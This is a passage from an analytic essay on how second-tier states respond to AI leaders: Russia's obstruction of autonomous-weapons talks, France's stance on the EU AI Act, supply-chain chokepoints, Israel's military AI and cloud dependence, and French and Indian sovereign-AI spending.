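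The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with 128 member countries that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision the majority supports, unlike in the UN General Assembly. In October 2026, fifty states, including France and Germany, asked the CCW's review conference for a strict mandate to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

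The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia delayed it on the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the text changed through the last night. Treaty supporters had begun with a binding protocol. To win over Russia and the United States, they retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and by two in the morning to a promise to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three the conference had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

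Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the talks were closed, so the account of who objected to what rests partly on what delegates said. The outcome is more certain, because ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the conference extended discussions until 2028 without committing to binding rules.

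For years in Geneva, Russia has defended its position by saying that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that states can't agree on how to define them, and that a treaty must respect countries' legitimate defence needs. It has also argued that more automated weapons could hit their targets more precisely and so harm fewer civilians. In 2017 it complained that there were no working examples to discuss, but if CSIS is right about the V2U drone, Russia has since produced one.

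Self-interest explains much of this. Russia is at war and short of soldiers, and cheap autonomous drones are among the few areas of AI where it does well. It would oppose a ban even if no other country had AI. But the exemption half of the test suggests that self-interest is not the whole explanation. A CCW protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and stayed exempt by refusing to join, but it blocked the rule instead.

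The best defence of Russia's conduct is that it is partly self-protective, because a treaty can hurt states that stay out of it. A treaty can stigmatise a weapon and make foreign suppliers more reluctant to sell parts, and Russia's drones are full of American components. Russia still seems to be obstructing the agreement without reducing any country's lead. The United States has the most advanced military AI and wanted much the same result, so Russia's veto left it freer.

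In Stedman's terms, Russia looks like a limited or greedy spoiler, because a total spoiler would have refused the last text too. Russia may also gain more from endless talks than from their collapse, since CCW members have less reason to write a treaty elsewhere while the talks continue.

Four days after the Geneva conference ended, a UN General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov told RIA Novosti that the supporters wanted a digital future that was not dictated by a few countries and corporations, and Vesti reports that the text opposes letting chosen states or companies monopolise AI. A country shut out of a monopoly would object to it whatever its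 other motives. The resolution does not cover military AI, so Russia could campaign against the leaders' dominance without limiting its own drones.

### France and the EU AI Act

France's case is more awkward because it usually presents itself as a builder of international rules. In November 2023, as the EU was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology.

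Mistral, then seven months old, was lobbying for the same thing. Cédric O, Macron's former minister for digital affairs, was one of its co-founding advisers. Negotiators agreed in December to keep the duties anyway. Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and noted that Britain would have no such rules. France held out until February 2024, asking for more protection of trade secrets, and then voted for the law with all the other member states.

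The final Act puts its heaviest duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents, on models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters, so it would have needed roughly 240 trillion tokens to cross the line, many times what developers were using. The Act also spares most open-weight models below the line from some of the paperwork. In practice the strictest rules fell first on American companies.

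France stopped fighting the law once it was tolerable for Mistral, as a government protecting a national company would, so it fails the test for a spoiler. Its original proposal was still odd for a state worried about American dominance, since it would have freed OpenAI and Google from the same duties. The proposal put the public interest in testing dangerous models at some risk, and the leader would have benefited most. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would give Europe an independent champion.

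At the UN, France backed negotiations on autonomous weapons but in 2025 opposed a text on nuclear command that demanded human control over nuclear weapons. France had already promised such control in 2022, with Britain and the United States. It seems to have objected to other states setting terms for its arsenal, and no exemption was available, so this case provides little evidence.

### The Paris summit

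Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that before the next summit they would publish plans for handling severe risks. France hosted that next summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Safety became part of one of its five themes, and the others included jobs, culture and public services. Headlines focused on investment, including the €109 billion Macron announced.

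France's reasons had some merit. Officials said the earlier summits had been too narrow and poorer countries cared more about access to AI than about hypothetical disasters. Macron also said Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity, and many safety researchers agreed.

France used the Paris summit to attract money, as most hosts would, and didn't veto anything. About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, so a host with a stricter agenda would probably have failed to get an American signature too. Still, France's use of the summit may have harmed safety diplomacy more than many deliberate attempts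 to spoil it, because the summits were the one regular meeting where heads of government discussed the risks of frontier models.

### When spoiling backfires

Copying gives the leader a reason to close access. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring some customers to provide government identification before using its most advanced models through its programming interface. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer its services, such as China, regardless of where those companies were based. It gave distillation as one of its reasons. Rules like these also inconvenience honest customers in second-tier countries.

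A simple example shows why followers might bring this on themselves. Suppose ten states can each gain 5 by distilling, and each campaign adds a 10% chance that the leader shuts everybody out, which costs every state 20. A single state compares a gain of 5 with an expected loss of 2 and goes ahead. If all ten reason like this, the chance of closure is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%,$$

and each state gains 5 but expects to lose 13. They would all do better to hold back, but none has a reason to do so alone.

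The June 2026 cut-off followed worries about Fable's safeguards, not a campaign of copying, so it isn't an example of this. Closing access also loses the leader sales and pushes customers towards rivals.

A state that blocks rules risks losing its veto, because other governments can negotiate without it. Governments that failed to get a landmine ban through the CCW wrote their own treaty in Ottawa in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Russia joined neither treaty and could not stop them. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate outside the CCW too. That threat has weakened because several of Russia's neighbours decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States or China would also cover few of the armies that matter most.

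Those who want an agreement can make matters worse by misjudging what kind of spoiler they face. In Stedman's scheme, as GSDRC's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* summarises it, concessions can satisfy a limited spoiler, but without clear limits they may start a cycle of grievance and reward. A greedy spoiler settles only if holding out does it enough harm. Making an adjustment for Mistral was probably worthwhile, because France wanted something specific and then voted for the law. In Geneva the majority kept making concessions through the night, and Russia faced no penalty for asking again.

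## Does specialising in a niche protect a state?

A state that specialises tries to profit from the leader's advantage rather than make it worth less by copying the leader's models or blocking its treaties. It supplies something the leader wants and hopes to get access, income and protection in return.

People use "niche" for two positions. A state may be excellent at using AI for some purpose, as Israel is in war and cyber security. Or it may hold a chokepoint, a supply that others need and can't soon replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's lithography machines. Excellence attracts customers, but it gives the state no leverage over those who can buy elsewhere.

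### When a chokepoint gives leverage

A chokepoint gives its holder leverage over a leader if the leader needs the good, can't replace it for years, and believes that the holder would withhold it. Suppose that going without the good would cost the leader $L$ a year, that a replacement would take $T$ years, and that the leader puts the probability of being refused at $w$. The most it should concede to keep the supply is then about

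$$w \times L \times T.$$

If $L$ is 100 and $T$ is 5, the leader should concede up to 250 when $w$ is 0.5, but only 5 when $w$ is 0.01. The problem is usually a low $w$, because withholding hurts the seller too and invites retaliation, though enthusiasts for chokepoints mostly talk about $L$ and $T$. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, therefore adds that the leader must lose more than the holder does, and that the holder must be able to survive whatever the leader does next. Forethought thinks the threat is credible only if the holder could really sell to China instead.

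Leverage may also work only once. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, calls it a possible "depreciating asset", because a leader that has been threatened will start looking for other suppliers.

### What Israel is good at

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, the office of Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, has found that the country's two main strengths are combining AI with cyber security and making practical inventions for use in the field, such as ways of dealing with drones. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* adds privileged data as another strength, especially for industrial and strategic uses.

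Veterans of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, founded many of the country's cyber companies. In 2025, Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which has founders from the unit.

Chip design is the nearest thing Israel has to a chokepoint. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, so the links between the chips matter almost as much as the chips. Much of Nvidia's technology for those links comes from Mellanox, an Israeli company it bought in 2020 for about $7 billion. Amazon designs its own AI chips largely at Annapurna Labs, another Israeli company, bought in 2015. The leader needs this work. But Nvidia and Amazon own the designs, so the Israeli government has nothing to withhold, and if it tried to interfere, the companies could move the work elsewhere. Britain similarly lost control of DeepMind when Google bought it.

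Israel does control its arms industry, but the United States limits its exports. In 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to China under American pressure. In 2005 a dispute over Israeli drones owned by China led the United States to suspend some military cooperation, and Israel tightened its export controls. Israel therefore gave up the alternative customer that Forethought describes, at least for weapons, long before the present AI race.

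### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known Israeli military AI systems help choose targets. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) combines intelligence from many sources and recommends buildings to attack, and analysts review the recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and in the 2021 war its new system produced 100 a day.

Lavender recommends people as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers. They said the system learned the habits of known militants, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with another militant. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 people as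 suspected militants early in the war.

The officers said the army approved the system after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. At that rate, it would have marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 by mistake. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Another program alerted them when he entered his home. They said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

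The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts independently examine every target under the rules of war. No outsider has inspected the system. But the Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find new members of armed groups from the features of known ones. The recording is hard to reconcile with the military's denial, although it doesn't show how carefully analysts checked the results in Gaza.

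Whatever their accuracy, these systems probably didn't need a frontier model. Scoring people on a list of features is an older kind of machine learning that requires a lot of data about them and somewhere to store and process it. Israel had the data from years of surveillance, and kept part of it on Microsoft's servers.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An earlier review by Microsoft had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft then opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it (Microsoft, 2025).

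On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. He also said it had never looked at the military's data, out of respect for customer privacy. Microsoft's own accounts and emails supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. The company continued its work protecting Israel from cyberattacks.

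The unit seems to have lost little. According to Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott*, it had reportedly withdrawn its data before the cut-off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the amount at up to 8,000 terabytes and cites sources who thought the data might be going to Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the military commented.

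Israel didn't break with Microsoft either. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the defence ministry still had many agreements with the company and was about to renew its contract. *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (Gilead, 2026) describes how civilian ministries have been moving to Amazon and Google. They might well have moved anyway, because those two companies had already beaten Microsoft to Nimbus, the government's main cloud contract. Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 and promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026).

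So an American company could disable part of one of the world's most capable intelligence units. The unit could cope by moving to another American company, but it would still depend on American suppliers. The Israel Democracy Institute warns that command systems, maps and training simulators now run on commercial clouds, and that Nimbus is subject to Google's and Amazon's rules on acceptable use. Globes reports that contract terms make it difficult for suppliers to cancel deals with the Israeli government. Those terms might deter a company from cancelling to protect its reputation, but they would not protect Israel against an order from Washington, which could apply to Microsoft, Amazon and Google on the same day.

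### Pax Silica and the national plan

Israel has responded mainly by moving closer to the United States. In December 2025 it was one of the first seven countries to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The following month it became the first country to sign a joint AI declaration with Washington, according to Report.az's *Israel becomes first country to sign joint AI declaration with US*. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) promises joint research in AI, chips, robotics and space and describes Israel as a future "Pax Silica node", but also states that it creates no legal obligations and commits nobody to spend money.

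Five months later, the June order against Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, including Israelis. Israel got no exemption for its military skill, its engineers or its new declaration during the roughly two and a half weeks that the restrictions lasted. Washington probably wasn't thinking about Israel at all, which is itself a problem for a state that relies on being valued.

Pax Silica has also become less exclusive. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that nine more parties joined at a summit in late June. Israelnetz's *Wie sich Israel die KI-Zukunft sichern will* (2026) reports that Israel and 33 other countries signed a joint statement there. On 15 November the members signed the San Francisco Declaration. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*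 (2026) describes plans for working groups to stop sensitive technology from leaking and to diversify supply chains. Askal praised the declaration's idea of "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which states protect their independence through alliances. These measures would help the United States keep its technology from China, but they would do much less to help Israel if the United States cut it off.

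Six days before the signing, Askal warned that within five to seven years states without a plan could lose much of their sovereignty to the foreign companies whose AI runs their water, power and hospitals. The national programme, which the government approved in June, concentrates on cyber AI and "physical AI" (robots and other machines). It also includes a quantum computer and a national AI institute, according to Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026).

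Israel's plan looks weaker in detail. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* calls it the fourth in seven years and says it has no itemised budget. The government wants up to 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors, compared with about 4,000 processors in its only civilian supercomputer. At $135,000 each, 100,000 would cost $13.5 billion, nearly four times what private investors put into Israeli AI companies in 2025. Officials would reportedly settle for 3,000 to 6,000 and hope that private firms buy the rest. The electricity regulator has paused approvals of new data-centre connections for four months, and the government may build the new supercomputer abroad because that would be faster.

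The directorate has also requested proposals for an Israeli language model, in case foreign companies refuse to serve Israel. An earlier attempt at a Hebrew model ended after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic is reportedly about to buy Decart, Israel's most promising AI developer.

### The Dutch test

ASML ought to be the best chokepoint any second-tier power could have. It makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in the world, about 70 a year. To produce the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, twice each, and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Catching up would cost tens of billions of dollars, and some of the knowledge isn't written down, because ASML's engineers learn to repair the machines by working on them.

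Dylan tested the value of this position by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about a dispute over ASML's older machines. The machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and can still print fairly advanced chips. From 2022 the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling the best of them to China, which was one of ASML's biggest customers.

The Dutch benefited from their position at first. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, partly to show the Dutch that it would share the losses. The Netherlands agreed to its own controls in January 2023, introduced them in June, and then let ASML keep shipping under licence. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

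The United States then lost patience, and in October 2023 it claimed authority over some less advanced Dutch machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch cancelled licences for the better machines in January 2024, and that September they matched the American rule. Several American officials told Dylan that they should have pushed harder and sooner. They had held back mainly because President Biden valued alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

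In the formula, the Americans put $w$ at about zero, with good reason. ASML gets its light source from its subsidiary in San Diego and makes EUV machines under a licence that goes back to American government research. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, Washington could block the supply of parts, and ASML would suffer first.

The interviews are limited evidence, because former officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. The Netherlands was also defending its exports, which mattered less to it than its independence would. A Dutch government that had lost access to AI its hospitals and army depended on might take risks that nobody took over sales to China. Still, the best chokepoint in the industry gained the Netherlands only about a year of extra sales.

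### South Korea, Taiwan and the time to replace them

South Korea's niche is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Taiwan's niche is making the processors themselves, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

A cutoff would take effect faster at some of the three chokepoints than at others. If ASML stopped selling machines, those already installed would keep printing chips for years, unless ASML also withdrew the engineers who maintain them. Its customers in Taiwan and South Korea would be hurt first. If TSMC or the Korean memory makers stopped, the supply of new AI chips would run out within months. Compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, so a leader that received no new chips for a year would end it with only $1/3.3$, or 30%, of the compute it had expected.

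| | Dutch lithography | South Korean memory | Taiwanese chip-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| If supply stopped | chip factories couldn't expand | few new AI chips within months | few new AI chips within months |
| American substitute | none close | Micron, the third-largest maker | Intel, and TSMC's plants in Arizona |
| Chinese substitute | a prototype EUV machine | CXMT, a generation or more behind | SMIC, without EUV machines |
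| Time for the US to replace it | perhaps ten years | perhaps two to four years | perhaps five to ten years |
| American hold over the supplier | parts and export rules | export rules and military protection | export rules, customers and military protection |

The times are rough guesses. The Dutch position should last longest against the United States, which would have to replace several suppliers at once. The German company Zeiss, for example, is the only maker of the mirrors used in EUV machines. China has more reason to hurry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for a working chip by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely.

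Of these specialised states, South Korea has the least leverage over the United States, because the American company Micron already makes high-bandwidth memory too and would need only more factories to replace Korean supply. South Korea has more leverage over China, since the shortage of foreign memory is one of the main limits on Huawei's output. But the US government decides how South Korea uses that leverage. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in South Korea.

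Taiwan could do the most damage by cutting off chip supplies, but it is the least able to threaten to do so. It relies on the United States to deter a Chinese invasion, so it could hardly cut off American companies. When Washington told TSMC in November 2024 to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, TSMC complied. TSMC has also pledged $165 billion for factories and research in Arizona, which will slowly reduce $T$. Taiwan tries to keep its newest processes at home for that reason. Its chips still give the United States a motive to defend it, even if Taiwan never threatens to withhold them.

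American pressure therefore already limits all three. The holders can refuse China when Washington asks them to, but they have never used their position to refuse Washington. Acting together might help, because a joint refusal would be harder to punish than a Dutch one. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, reports that after the June cut-off Judith Dada proposed in the Economist that the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and others bargain together for access to American models. The Stanford memo predicts that Washington will respond to such projects by offering members separate deals.

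### Which niche suits which future?

In the Carnegie scheme, skill at using AI is most valuable in Adopt for Advantage, the scenario where progress is slow and good models are cheap. A state can spend years perfecting drones or hospital software. Nobody can do much harm by cutting off a customer, so a chokepoint is mainly a source of income. Brookings sees the most realistic opening for middle powers in physical and industrial AI, which is close to what Israel has chosen.

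In Transform or Die, models are still cheap but improve quickly, so some specialities may not survive. If the next general model can find and fix security flaws as well as an Israeli company can, customers will stop paying the company. Expertise that depends on private data, machinery or long field experience should last longer than clever software.

Tiered Access suits the holders of chokepoints best. The leader rations its best models, so they have something to bargain for, and slow progress keeps $T$ long. A state like Israel could also do fairly well, because American agencies might want a skilled intelligence partner on the top tier, though it would be there only by invitation.

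A state needs leverage most in Chokepoint World, but it also has the least time to use it there. Winter-Levy suggests finding a place in the supply chain, or some other way to make the United States reluctant to cut the state off. The leader would lose more from every month without chips, which raises $L$, but its AI could help design replacements, which lowers $T$. The need for factories and hands-on skills would slow the replacement process, so ASML might keep its value for some years after a chip designer had lost it. Even so, the Netherlands would do better to bargain for access before the leader pulls away. Israel would have little to bargain with, because its drones, cyber tools and targeting systems would compete with models it wasn't allowed to buy.

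## Why do France and India build their own AI if they cannot lead?

France and India both pay for models worse than those they could buy from American companies or download free from Chinese ones. Both governments justify this with the idea of sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can develop, run or control without another state's permission. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) points out that control comes in degrees. A country may control its data and models while foreigners supply its chips.

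A weaker model that a state controls itself works like insurance. The money looks wasted in most years, but hospitals and ministries can keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws.

Both countries had seen small cut-offs before the one in June 2026. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. India had not sanctioned the company. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. In August the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, and he lost his accounts with several American companies.

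### When is the insurance worth buying?

Suppose that a country gets value $V$ a year from foreign models, that the chance of a cut-off in any year is $p$, and that a cut-off lasts $T$ years. The country's own model would preserve a share $s$ of the value during the cut-off, and its next-best fallback would preserve a share $s_0$. The model is then worth, per year,

$$p \times V \times T \times (s - s_0).$$

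The table uses illustrative numbers, with $V$ at $60 billion, a little under 2% of French GDP, and a cut-off that lasts six months.

| Situation | Chance of a cut-off (p) | Share kept with own model (s) | Share kept with fallback (s₀) | Worth of own model per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback at all | 5% | 0.8 | 0 | $1.2bn |
| Good open-weight models available | 5% | 0.8 | 0.7 | $0.15bn |
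| The same, but cut-offs are more likely | 20% | 0.8 | 0.7 | $0.6bn |
| Chinese developers stop publishing | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | $0.75bn |
| Large frontier premium | 5% | 0.3 | 0.2 | $0.15bn |

A state with chips and engineers can run a downloaded model. In the second row, this provides seven-eighths of the protection, and training a national model adds the remaining eighth. So computing capacity is usually the first thing to buy, and the strongest reason to train models as well is the fear that developers will stop releasing free ones.

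The last row is a problem for supporters of sovereign AI. A cut-off hurts most when the frontier premium is large, but that is also when a second-rate national model replaces little of what the country has lost. With these numbers, the country would lose $21 billion in six months even with its own model running.

The formula leaves out some benefits. A leader gains less by cutting off a country that can cope, so owning a model may make a cutoff less likely (a lower $p$) and may also get the country a better price. A data centre earns money even in ordinary years, so only the part of its cost that revenue doesn't cover counts as an insurance premium. For an army, losing its AI in the middle of a war could matter far more than any lost share of GDP, so defence is the easiest case to justify.

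India's main AI programme costs about $250 million a year, which is reasonable in several rows of the table, though India's $V$ may be lower than France's. France's national AI strategy has cost €2.4 billion over three phases, according to the French Sénat. Emmanuel Macron's newest plan would mobilise about €10 billion a year across Europe. That is far too much to spend on insurance alone, so most of it would have to earn a commercial return.

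### Mistral and its backers

Three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it.

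Mistral's shareholders now include ASML, which led the previous funding round and is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Samsung, one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung's stake might help Mistral when memory is scarce, though it doesn't oblige Samsung to serve Mistral first.

Mistral's investors also include Nvidia, BlackRock, Salesforce's venture arm and the Californian fund a16z. Their stakes threaten its independence less than critics sometimes suggest, because a minority shareholder can't switch off a model. A sale of the whole company, like Google's purchase of Britain's DeepMind, would be a greater threat, but French law lets the government block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI.

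Mistral argues that customers used to ask who could build the most powerful model and now ask how to use AI without giving up control. Its own models trail the best, so it has an obvious motive to say this. But more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, pay for its services, so some demand for control is real. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can download them and keep using them whatever happens to the company.

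The new money is still small by American standards. America's biggest technology companies spend €3 billion on compute clusters in about two days. Mistral has its own computing site, filled with Nvidia chips, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It also sells its models through the clouds of Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

### Pledges and power lines

Most of the €109 billion that Macron announced in February 2025 was foreign money. Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros* lists €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield and up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, including finance for a one-gigawatt data centre.

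Investors pledged a second wave of funding at a summit in 2026. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, counts more than €110 billion for about 10 gigawatts of capacity, including €75 billion for three sites in northern France. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, attributes the €75 billion to the Japanese group SoftBank but puts the summit's total at €93 billion.

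Very little of this can be running yet. Europe 2031 projected that all of Europe would have around 2 gigawatts of AI capacity by the end of 2026, and France has only part of that. The Emirati campus, at Fouju south-east of Paris, was never due to start operating before 2028.

Developers have reserved electricity much faster than they have built data centres. Breizh-info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026) cites an analysis by the Shift Project, a French energy and climate think tank. According to that analysis, data-centre projects had reserved 5 gigawatts of grid capacity at the end of 2024, 14 in November 2025 and nearly 21 in October 2026. France's average electricity demand is only about 50 gigawatts.

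Many of these projects will probably never be built. The high scenario in The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) has French data centres using 80 terawatt-hours a year in 2035, or a constant 9 gigawatts. Developers have already reserved more than twice that.

France's surplus of electricity is a real asset. In 2024 the country's net exports came to about 89 terawatt-hours, an average of about 10 gigawatts, which American developers would be eager to have. Over 95% of its output in 2025 came from nuclear and renewable sources. French reactors don't depend on Russian or Gulf gas, though they do need imported uranium.

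But a national electricity surplus doesn't guarantee a data center a grid connection where it needs one. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans* that operators in the most crowded parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get permits and build. Phantom projects in the queue lengthen the wait. The Shift Project says the surplus itself could disappear by 2035 as French cars, heating and factories switch to electricity.

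French companies hold only 9% of the capacity reserved for these data centres. An American owner would remain subject to American law, and a data centre in Picardy that sells all its computing to a laboratory in California would not help a French hospital during a cut-off. The Shift Project therefore doubts that hosting more data centres makes France more sovereign. The foreign sites still have some value to France, which can tax and regulate them and might seize them in an extreme emergency.

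Even if investors kept every promise they made in 2025, France would have less AI computing capacity than its share of the world economy. A policy paper from geopolitique.eu (2025) estimated that matching that share would take 20 gigawatts by 2030 and cost €250–300 billion, more than twice the sum Macron had announced. The paper's minimum target was 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028.

### The French armed forces

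In 2024 the French defence ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD, with a budget of around €300 million a year. It develops some systems itself and buys others for all branches of the armed forces. At the end of 2025 the ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral that lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

The agreement protects the army from a supplier's own objections as well as from an order from Washington. Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli intelligence unit because it objected to how the unit used them, and Anthropic has quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. With the weights on its own machines, the French army doesn't have to worry that a supplier will cut off access in the middle of an operation.

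France relies more on foreign suppliers for its machines than for its models. AMIAD's classified supercomputer, Asgard, is in a fort at Suresnes, outside Paris, and has no connection to the internet. The ministry chose the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and its French partner Orange over the French supercomputer maker Atos, and the processors come from Nvidia. The United States cannot switch Asgard off remotely, but France would need American permission to replace it with a similar machine.

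French intelligence has similarly depended on American software. The domestic service, the DGSI, began using Palantir's data-analysis tools after the 2015 terrorist attacks and renewed the contract in December 2025 because it had found no French product ready to replace them.

### Scale through Europe

France can't pay for frontier-scale computing alone, so Macron wants Europe to share the cost. In November 2026 he set a goal of one gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2028, with part of Europe's computing reserved for European companies. Njeh (2026) reports in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* that Macron put the cost at about €50 billion over five years and said it would let Mistral stay in the competition or even go further.

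One gigawatt could run roughly 700,000 leading chips, which would give Mistral far more computing power than it has now. But it is only about 3% of the power that the world's AI data centres can already draw, and the leaders will have built much more by 2028. Mistral would be keeping up with other followers, which may be enough for insurance.

On 2 December seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. It will start with just over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Leicht thinks a serious attempt at the frontier would cost $500 billion. The initial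 funding is about 0.2% of that, so the laboratory's best chance is to find a cheaper method.

The laboratory joins several European AI projects. *Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) describes a plan by 19 EU states to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI. *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU opened a call in July for seven very large computing centres. Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other groups made a joint pledge on the day the laboratory launched, and *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (Euronews, 2026) reports the hope that their projects could generate up to €150 billion a year.

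Some of this division of labour is sensible, since a car maker and a research laboratory need different things. But each programme has its own rules and applicants, and governments will want a site or a contract in return for their money. Building seven centres in seven countries is politically easier than building one big one, but it is worse for training a large model, which needs its chips close together.

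Nvidia gains from nearly all of these plans. Euronews' *France carves its own path in AI race with Nvidia’s help* (2026) puts the company's investments in Europe at almost $10 billion. Every government that wants its own AI is another customer for Nvidia's chips, so the company has a commercial reason to encourage these plans.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's programme is cheaper than France's and more widely spread. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, somewhat under half of it for compute. Private Indian companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the rent for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies, which lowers the price to around 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour.

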